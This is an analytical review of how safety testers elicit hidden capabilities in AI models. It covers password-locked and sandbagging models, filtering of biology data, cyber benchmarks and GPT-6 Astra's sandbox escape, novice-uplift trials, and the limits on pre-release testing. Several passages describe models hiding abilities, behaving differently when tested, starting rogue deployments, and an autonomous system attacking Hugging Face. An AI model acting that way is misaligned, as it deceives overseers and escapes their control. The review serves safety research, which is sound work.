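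The models also differed from the start. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder was older and often got stuck repeating one command. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks to train such behavior out of gpt-oss, although many bad habits remained.

Fine-tuning did help in the Princeton-led study, but the practice and test puzzles came from the same competition, so the model could learn its conventions and recurring tricks. OpenAI's model was trained on easier puzzles and then had to solve professional ones, which is a harder test of whether training adds skill.

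Chance may also have contributed. If the 36 test puzzles are a random sample of similar ones, a score of 58% has a standard error of about 8 points. The gain of at least 23 points is too large to dismiss as chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

OpenAI's study does not include prompt refinement, the method that worked best in the Princeton-led study. It is unclear from the two papers whether prompt refinement would have helped gpt-oss, but trying it would have taken few resources. A worst-case test that relies on extensive retraining can still miss a gain from a better way of retrying.

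### Recovering a capability that researchers have hidden

A tester cannot know how much of an ordinary model's capability remains undiscovered. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a known capability and checking how much of it different methods recover.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers could then measure the elicitation gap directly by comparing the performance they elicited without the password to the model's score with it.

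On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise than a full solution.

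The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but stayed below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the stronger model learns to imitate the weaker one's mistakes, the tester will underestimate the stronger model's capability.

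Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked other subjects, even when each had a different password. That would help a tester who can safely write demonstrations for ordinary biology but not for making a pathogen. However, all of those subjects had been used to lock the model. Fine-tuning recovered much less capability when the demonstrations came from subjects that had not been used this way.

They also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, repeating the cycle up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability at programming, but failed at mathematics when the model was imitating one that almost never got a problem right. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, all 640 answers will be wrong more than half the time, and the model will then be trained only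 on mistakes. A tester who tries to train a model directly on a cyber range it never completes faces the same difficulty, unless partial progress also earns a reward.

These locks may be easier to open than the obstacles in ordinary models, because the researchers had specifically trained the models to do the hidden task well. In a small-scale check, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

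In a later experiment, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the safety organisation FAR.AI split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. The other, with three or four members, had limited time to identify which models did so. These testers had 160 person-hours to prompt the models, read their answers and inspect their internals, followed by 80 more in which they could also train the models.

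Prompting misled the testers. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Some of the honest models improved more than Cedar, a model that hid abilities across many subjects. By the end of the first phase, the testers had classified only one of the five models correctly, and they named Cedar as the only one safe to release.

Training worked much better. The testers repeatedly trained each suspect model on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. Cedar then did even better than it had with its password, and the testers correctly changed their minds about it.

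The testers failed to catch the other model, Oak, because 80 person-hours were too few for them to try retraining on every task. Oak hid only its skill at hacking puzzles, and only when the list of available tools had its usual indentation. Training it on other subjects did not restore the hacking skill, and the testers did not train it on a hacking puzzle. When the researchers did this after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

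Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so the demonstration must have added something beyond the hidden skill. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model has a hidden skill, since models with no hidden skill sometimes improve too. Where the gain came from matters less in a test of dangerous capability, because an attacker who can retrain the model gets all 35 points.

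Taylor and colleagues trained the models to comply with harmful requests until refusals almost disappeared, but this did not recover any hidden abilities, and performance on most tests fell. Testing a helpful-only model therefore does not guarantee that the tester will see everything it can do. However, Taylor and colleagues report that *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) found that either a few demonstrations or training against refusals could recover hidden abilities. They note that earlier studies often used anti-refusal examples much closer to the test tasks, which would make recovery easier.

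A single demonstration may not work as well in the most important tests. A model that reasons at length could do worse after imitating another model's style, and nobody may be able to write a perfect answer for open-ended research. Taylor and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning in such cases, if the testers can judge the results. But this brings back the problem of a model that rarely or never succeeds, and a model that deliberately holds back could avoid the training by never producing a good attempt to reward.

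### Restoring knowledge that training left out

A password-locked model already has the ability the tester is looking for. Retraining should be harder if a model never learned the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch, with and without text on biological topics that might help someone make a weapon.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8% to 9% of all documents. Models trained on the filtered data knew much less about the dangerous topics and showed no overall loss of other knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues measured the dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous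 information, and with a version in which the model did not see the answer options.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text in 10,000 steps, or updates of the weights. The filtered models resisted this retraining, which was more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Those safeguards, which developers add after the main training, can fail even without an attack. One called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal signals when a forbidden topic comes up, quickly stopped working after the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models did not recover any dangerous knowledge when trained on the same articles.

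Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the tokens used in the models' original training. If the removed documents were of average length, it is also less than 1% of the text that the strict filter removed, although much of that text was harmless. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of retraining does not restore the knowledge, but it does not show how much retraining would.

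O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone who can run a hundred probably has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the harder constraint. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are fairly harmless. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble. An attacker with the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumes could probably afford to assemble it if they could find the experts. A lone attacker who could easily pay for the compute might still be unable to afford the data.

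An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. A tester who only retrains a filtered model, or only connects it to a search engine, could conclude that the safeguards hold even though doing both defeats them.

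The gpt-oss study had a less encouraging result on filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model that performs about as well on general tests. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they also did about equally well in biology, so reducing the data had apparently not made gpt-oss weaker in the subject.

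The two findings are compatible. Halving the number of examples still leaves the model many chances to learn a fact, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every example. The gpt-oss result may be mildly reassuring about retraining, because if halving the biology text barely reduced the model's capability, an attacker may gain little by retraining the model on the other half. Wallace and colleagues draw that inference cautiously, and still list the missing hazardous documents as a reason they may have underestimated the model.

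### What testers still cannot compare

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews what researchers know about safeguards that people can tamper with. It reports conflicting results on filtering training data, which seem to depend on details that developers often do not publish, such as how much text they removed. Filtering appears to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. It may be least suited to hacking, because attack and defence require much of the same knowledge.

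Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that knows nothing about a field can make up for it by searching the web during a complex task. The passages given to the model in *Deep Ignorance* contained the answer, so the model did not have to find it. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, filtering could still help against an attacker with a search engine, despite the results with prepared passages.

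It is also unclear which modifications a worst-case test should include. Most studies use fine-tuning, but people can also remove parts of a model, merge it with another, store its weights at lower precision or manipulate its internal signals. Fine-tuning alone has many settings, and a safeguard that survives one learning rate or dataset can fail with another. Testers cannot try every combination. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it adversarially before release.

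Researchers have not agreed on a unit for measuring tampering effort. Greenblatt and colleagues count demonstrations, O'Brien and colleagues count steps and tokens, Wei and colleagues count hours on a chip, and Wallace and colleagues describe an attacker's budget in dollars. Converting between these units requires knowing the size of the model, the price of compute and the cost of the data. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that withstands many steps may still be cheap to defeat.

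That price applies to small models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, argues that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, which limits this risk mainly to well-resourced actors. But it also notes that anyone who produces a harmful version can pass it on to many users. A lone attacker who couldn't afford the retraining can then download the result, so a tester who matches only that attacker's budget will underestimate what he can get from the model.

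## Comparisons between teams and between users

A team that varies its own prompts and budgets is still limited to its own ideas, so another team has to try the same test to find what the first one missed. Two well-known retests from 2024 involved hacking tasks and used models that are now far behind the best.

### Two retests from 2024

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from 2024, tested whether models could find and exploit memory errors in small programs. Every model did badly, and Meta concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt this kind of hacking. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because the model received a program's source code and had to reply at once with an input that would break it, without writing out any reasoning.

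The Project Naptime system gave a model up to 16 steps in which to reason at length, browse the code, run scripts, use a debugger and submit answers to an automatic check. The top score on Meta's buffer-overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and on its "advanced memory corruption" tests from 0.24 to 0.76.

Naptime's best scores also came from 20 attempts at each task, which could have produced much of the gain by themselves. Glazunov and Brand therefore gave Meta's original prompt 20 attempts too. GPT-4 Turbo's average scores were:

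| Setup | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The new setup accounts for most of the gain on buffer overflows. On memory corruption, neither the new setup nor the extra attempts raised the score much alone, but together they doubled it.

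The memory-corruption scores in the table are lower than the headline figure because they come from a corrected version of the test. Many of the original programs contained a check that the model could crash with almost any unexpected character, and removing the check cut Naptime's score from 0.76 to 0.55. The starting figure of 0.24 is also too high for a fair comparison, since GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.16 in Meta's paper. Adding a tool that detects crashes more reliably doubled that score to 0.32 without changing the model's instructions.

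Some of the failures came from a poorly explained task. Meta's prompt for the buffer-overflow tests did not mention that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with 20 attempts.

The other retest used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level. Its creators had reported a score of 40% with GPT-4, Google DeepMind had reported 29% with Gemini 1.0, and a specialised agent called EnIGMA had reached 72%. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reached 95%. They worked at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used fairly ordinary methods:

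- The agent saw its full history instead of only the last five steps, and had 30 turns instead of 10.
- They installed common hacking tools and made the model write its commands in a fixed format.
- The model wrote down a thought before each action, and a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote a plan partway through.
- The agent had five attempts at each puzzle.

They also left out 15 puzzles, most of which needed websites that were no longer available. This makes the comparison with EnIGMA less impressive. If EnIGMA had failed all 15, its 72 successes would be 85% of the remaining puzzles.

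The jump from 29% to 95% mixes a change of model with changes to the agent, the number of attempts and the set of puzzles. Turtayev and colleagues also tested variations that allow a better comparison. In the original agent, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 puzzles with ten attempts at each. In the final agent, with GPT-4o also writing the plan, it solved 79 with five attempts at each. The improvements to the agent therefore added about 36 puzzles, or 42 percentage points, even with half as many attempts. No single improvement explains the gain, because removing any one of them reduced the number solved by between 2 and 8.

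Turtayev and colleagues suspected that some of the answers were in the models' training data. That would raise the scores, but it cannot easily explain the difference between two agents that use the same model. A bigger problem is that they describe no separate practice set, and apparently studied and fixed the agent's failures on the same puzzles that they used for the final score. Some of the gain may therefore not carry over to new puzzles. The same doubt applies to their chart of the score rising over weeks of work, which is otherwise a rare record of how capability grows with testers' labour.

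If a second team gets a higher score with the same model, the first team's score understated what the model can do. Published retests don't establish how much first scores usually understate capability, because teams that fail to improve on a score have little reason to publish. If twenty teams each spend a month on a test and only the one that doubles the score writes a paper, readers won't learn about the other nineteen attempts. METR is an exception, since it published its finding that Claude Code and Codex did not significantly beat its own scaffolds.

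### Paying outsiders to compete

A contest avoids some of this bias because it scores weak entries too. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two hacking contests, held in March 2025, that Palisade had opened to AI agents. The first had 20 puzzles, ran for 48 hours and offered $7,500 in prizes. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one puzzle. Six of these were AI teams, which together entered seven agents.

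Four of the seven agents solved 19 puzzles, one solved 18 and two solved 14. The best and median agents solved the same number, but the puzzles were too easy to separate the leaders, so the contest gives little evidence of how far the best team is ahead of a typical one. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own agent, built on the design that had reached 95% on InterCode-CTF, would solve about half. That agent solved 14 and tied for last, which shows that Palisade's best design of a few months earlier was a poor guide to what other agents could do.

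In the second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, the top agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles. The other three agents, all from Palisade, solved 5, 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the puzzles required interacting with outside machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. This one missing function could account for much of the gap. Only two teams took part, so the results don't show what a typical team would have scored.

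Even the winner's 20 came from far less than a full effort. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a later account by the winning team, CAI, reports that the team's agent ran for only three hours of a contest that lasted several days. The team was in 22nd place at that point, and finished 859th out of more than 8,000 teams as people went on solving puzzles. A developer therefore could not safely treat the best contest score as the most that outsiders could achieve.

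The team behind the agent CAI reported about 500 hours of development, while the entrant behind another agent, Imperturbable, reported 17. Both agents solved 19 puzzles in the first contest, though CAI was faster. The 17 hours went into adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code, which other people had spent far longer building. An outside actor can use the same software, so the hours they work may understate the labour behind their attack.

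The prize money also understates the cost. If CAI had won the whole $7,500, it would have earned $15 for each hour of development. Entrants evidently had other reasons to take part, and a developer could not count on hiring such people at that rate for every new model.

The contest also did not attract the people Palisade had expected. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted. CAI's developer, also a startup, and three individuals volunteered without an invitation. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the other startups had no need to prove themselves in public, and criminals have even less reason to. The results may also partly reflect human skill, since *CAI* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes its entry as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision.

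Contests are still a useful check, because their entrants do not share the organiser's assumptions about how to build an agent. They suit models that are already public, because a contest before release would require the developer to give many strangers access to a model whose dangers it had not yet measured.

### How far published tests trail the best models

Most academic tests of language models are never repeated, and many use a model that was already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far behind the tested models were. The researchers found 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, of which 18,574 tested a language model on work in medicine, law, education, programming, science or another applied field. An AI model sorted the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of its work.

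The study scored each model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. A paper's gap is the difference in ECI score between the best model available when its researchers ran their test and the best model they tested. Across the 12,668 papers with usable data, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released about nine months apart. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, with a 95% interval of 3.75 to 4.45.

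The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. In the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers may have been prepared with unusual care, but their median suggests that much of the reported gap depends on the assumed dates.

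The audit's findings on reporting do not depend on those dates. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether it was on. Only about 1% of full texts reported all the settings that applied to their model. Yet the researchers estimate that 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. A reader who sees that "AI" failed at a task often cannot tell whether a stronger model, or the same model with tools, would have succeeded.

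Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers that report failure used weaker models than papers that report success, and found no clear difference. They did not rerun any of the tests, so they do not know how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

One example illustrates how much a score could change. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on a set of software repairs, and nine successive downgrades of the model and its setup lower that score to about 10%. But six of the nine steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also change the model, so the example cannot show how much of the loss comes from poor elicitation.

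The audit covers ordinary uses of AI, not tests for dangerous capability. Testers with early access to a new model avoid the problem of studying an outdated one. But a government or developer that uses published research to judge what the public can already do with AI may be relying on results from models released a year or two earlier.

### Different verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Testers can disagree even when they have the same new model. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI before its release in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* bases its main results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular concluded that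 the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by the company's own experts on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, both hardened against attack. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and asked the model to adapt its attack. Astra broke into the public release after another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the system within 12 hours.

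OpenAI tested Astra in Codex at a very high effort setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task). Irregular tested it without internet access and did not publish its time limits or token budgets. The targets also differed, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered most. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra took over a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra also escaped the sandbox.

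The difference affected a major decision. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level, and cited the attacks on the browser and operating system among its evidence. Astra also took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network in every run that finished. OpenAI would have had much weaker grounds for its conclusion if it had relied on Irregular's results for hardened targets.

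Irregular's failures are valid evidence of what Astra did on those targets under Irregular's conditions, but OpenAI's successes show that Astra could do more. When one competent team succeeds where another fails, the success should normally settle what the model can do, provided that somebody has checked it. OpenAI could use far more computing time on its own model than most outside testers could afford.

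### Novices in a laboratory

Hacking tests usually let the model work by itself. In biology, a person would also have to do laboratory work to cause harm, so the result depends on the user as well as the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

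The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no instructions. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved.

The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

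Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The range is again wide, from 0.74 to 2.62.

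The participants did not use the models very intensively. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the tasks often required them to judge what they saw. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, while AISI has allowed 50 million for a single attempt at a hacking puzzle. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, but the extra use may still have helped, because those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

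The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the central tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better tools and more practised users could change them.

### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference in a study without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology-related tests. Ten had no science background and answered many questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

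Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, a factor of about 3.5. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts.

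Zhang and colleagues also gave the tests to the models alone. On most tests, the best model did better than the novices who used models.

| Test | Model alone | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 49% | 25% | 33% |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory research questions) | 61% | 42% | not given |
| Human pathogens | 41% (average model) | 41% | 31% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21% | 28% | not given |

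The two exceptions are weak. On the human-pathogen test, the novices only matched the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam, they beat the best model, but they could search the web and the models answered without tools. A few participants also found its questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early.

Several things could explain why the novices did worse than the models they were using. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and a novice may not know which to trust. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so many novices would have improved their scores by copying the model's answer.

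### What a user's skill adds

When a model can answer the questions by itself, a trial with novices measures how people currently use AI, not the most they could get from it. Following the model's advice more closely takes no expertise, and people may learn to do it quickly. A developer who wants to know what a determined novice could achieve on such questions should also look at the model's own score, which can change fast. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tested Astra on the virology test where Zhang and colleagues' novices had scored 28%. OpenAI reports that Astra, with its production safeguards off, scored 57.8% on the questions it did not refuse.

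Laboratory work takes more than copying a model's answer, because the user has to carry out the procedure, notice when it has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough for the model to help. Hong and colleagues could not compare users with a model working alone, because a chatbot cannot handle cells. Their trial gives some reason to think that a model's high score on biology questions overstates what an untrained person could do with it in a laboratory, at least with the models of mid-2025, but it cannot rule out a substantial benefit.

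Neither study measured what AI adds for skilled people. The experts in the computer study worked without models, and the laboratory trial excluded anyone with much experience. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. But experts might gain less, because they already know much of what the model could tell them. A trial with undergraduates cannot support a limit on what a trained biologist could do with AI, because that would require testers of comparable skill.

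In hacking, the importance of the operator's skill seems to be changing. In 2024, experienced people could greatly raise a model's score by giving it better tools. In OpenAI's tests of Astra in 2026, the experts supplied a goal, the target's source code and standard software, and OpenAI forbade them to contribute ideas. Much less expert users could perhaps start such a run if they had the same access and could pay for it. But the experts noticed that the first browser tested lacked some of its usual protections. A novice might have missed this and stopped with an attack that did not work on the version people use.

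## Time and access in actual pre-release tests

OpenAI sets the time and access for its own tests of its models, but outside testers have to work with what the developer grants them, often in the last weeks before a release. Most of the detailed accounts of outside testers' time and access concern OpenAI's models.

### Months for GPT-4, days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had only days, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted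 to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

According to Windows Central, which cites the same report, GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months into their work. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed them. This is an anecdote about one early model, but testers rarely disclose how far into a test a capability first appeared.

OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning its models on custom data. The Financial Times also reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised the practice of testing checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training, because OpenAI kept developing the model afterwards.

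OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI added that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. It later told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, that outside testers of o3 had received final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints.

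Automation addresses only part of the complaint, because someone still has to read the failures and fix the scaffold. METR, one of o3's outside testers, said it had relatively little time with o3 and o4-mini and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

### Seven tests from 2025 and 2026

METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave GPT-5's outside testers early checkpoints and some of its own results. Cyber and biology testers could use versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's raw reasoning.

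METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR also examined models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The table also includes tests by Irregular and AISI, and an outside review of OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss.

| Test | Time | Version and access | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | "Relatively little" | Early checkpoints and, for o3, launch candidates | How much more elicitation would add |
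| METR, GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks before release | Early checkpoints | Alignment and misuse, which METR did not assess |
| Outside reviewers, gpt-oss, 2025 | Several weeks | Records of OpenAI's tests and details of its retraining | Whether another team could have retrained it better |
| METR, four companies' internal models, early 2026 | Four-week assessment window | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Small "rogue deployments" |
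| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not stated | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | The model's time horizon |
| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not stated | No internet access | Whether it could break into hardened targets with more resources |
| AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Four days on its hardest range | Cyber safeguards off | Whether it could beat active defenders |

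The number of days can understate a tester's effort. AISI needed only four days for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs because it had already built the range. But if the model had failed, AISI could not have learned much from one run before starting the next. At the pace of the slower GPT-6 Astra, only two typical runs, one after the other, would have fit into four days. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, one more than the three that Charnock and colleagues consider too short to find more than the obvious problems.

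A longer test may also examine a different danger. METR spent its four weeks with GPT-5 on dangers from the model acting by itself. It did not assess misuse, including help with biological or chemical weapons, so its report cannot be used to set an upper limit on what an outside actor could do with the model.

Access to retraining is harder to arrange. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its retraining of gpt-oss rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major developers have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. OpenAI changed the retraining in response to the reviewers' comments, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a review can find mistakes in a method, but it is less likely to find a much better method, like those the second teams found in the 2024 retests of hacking skill. METR's list of everything OpenAI provided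 for GPT-5.6 Sol includes neither fine-tuning nor the weights.

METR had its broadest access for the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months.

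### What the developer lets testers publish

The developer has usually reviewed these accounts before publication. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require testers to get its written approval before they publish, and treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy. METR had an informal understanding that the review of its Sol report would not cover its conclusions about risk, and it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

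The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the public version, though they could redact their own non-public information. They could also leave the exercise without a public announcement, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. It contested few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

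METR accepts model access and free tokens for this work but no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A tester who relies on a company's goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to be careful not to offend it, even without being paid. Government testers can be in a similar position, since OpenAI's work with the British and American institutes began with voluntary agreements, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

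### What a record of constraints can show

A record of days and access describes the conditions under which a tester worked, but not how much capability the tester missed. METR had little time with o3 and four weeks with GPT-5, but the models were different too, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of the extra time. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, states that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre lack the time and access for rigorous tests. That judgement may well be right, but it does not measure the elicitation gap.

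To measure the gap, somebody would have to test the same version of a model for longer. For example, a developer could release a model on schedule and keep the version that METR tested available for two more months, so that METR could publish a second score beside the first. If METR also reran its original scaffold, readers could see how much of any gain came from its additional work and how much from chance.

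### Why testing only the final version misses risks

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident arose much earlier in development than outside testers usually get access, so more days with the finished model would not have helped them catch it. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the developer with access equivalent to an employee's.

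Developers often use a model internally long before releasing it. During that time, a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. A tester who receives only the model can't check those procedures.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that a model capable of deception could then behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Testers might be able to detect this from training records when they cannot detect it from the final model. For example, a model's reasoning during training might show that it is trying to please the grader instead of doing the task. If the developer adds examples of better-looking reasoning and this warning sign disappears, the model may have stopped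 trying to please the grader, or it may only have stopped writing that down. A tester who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell which.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes three kinds of outside review for this purpose:

- Evaluators test checkpoints from different stages of training, either directly or by sending the developer tests to run.
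- They inspect the training examples, the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning, and records of the model's attempts.
- They go through a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

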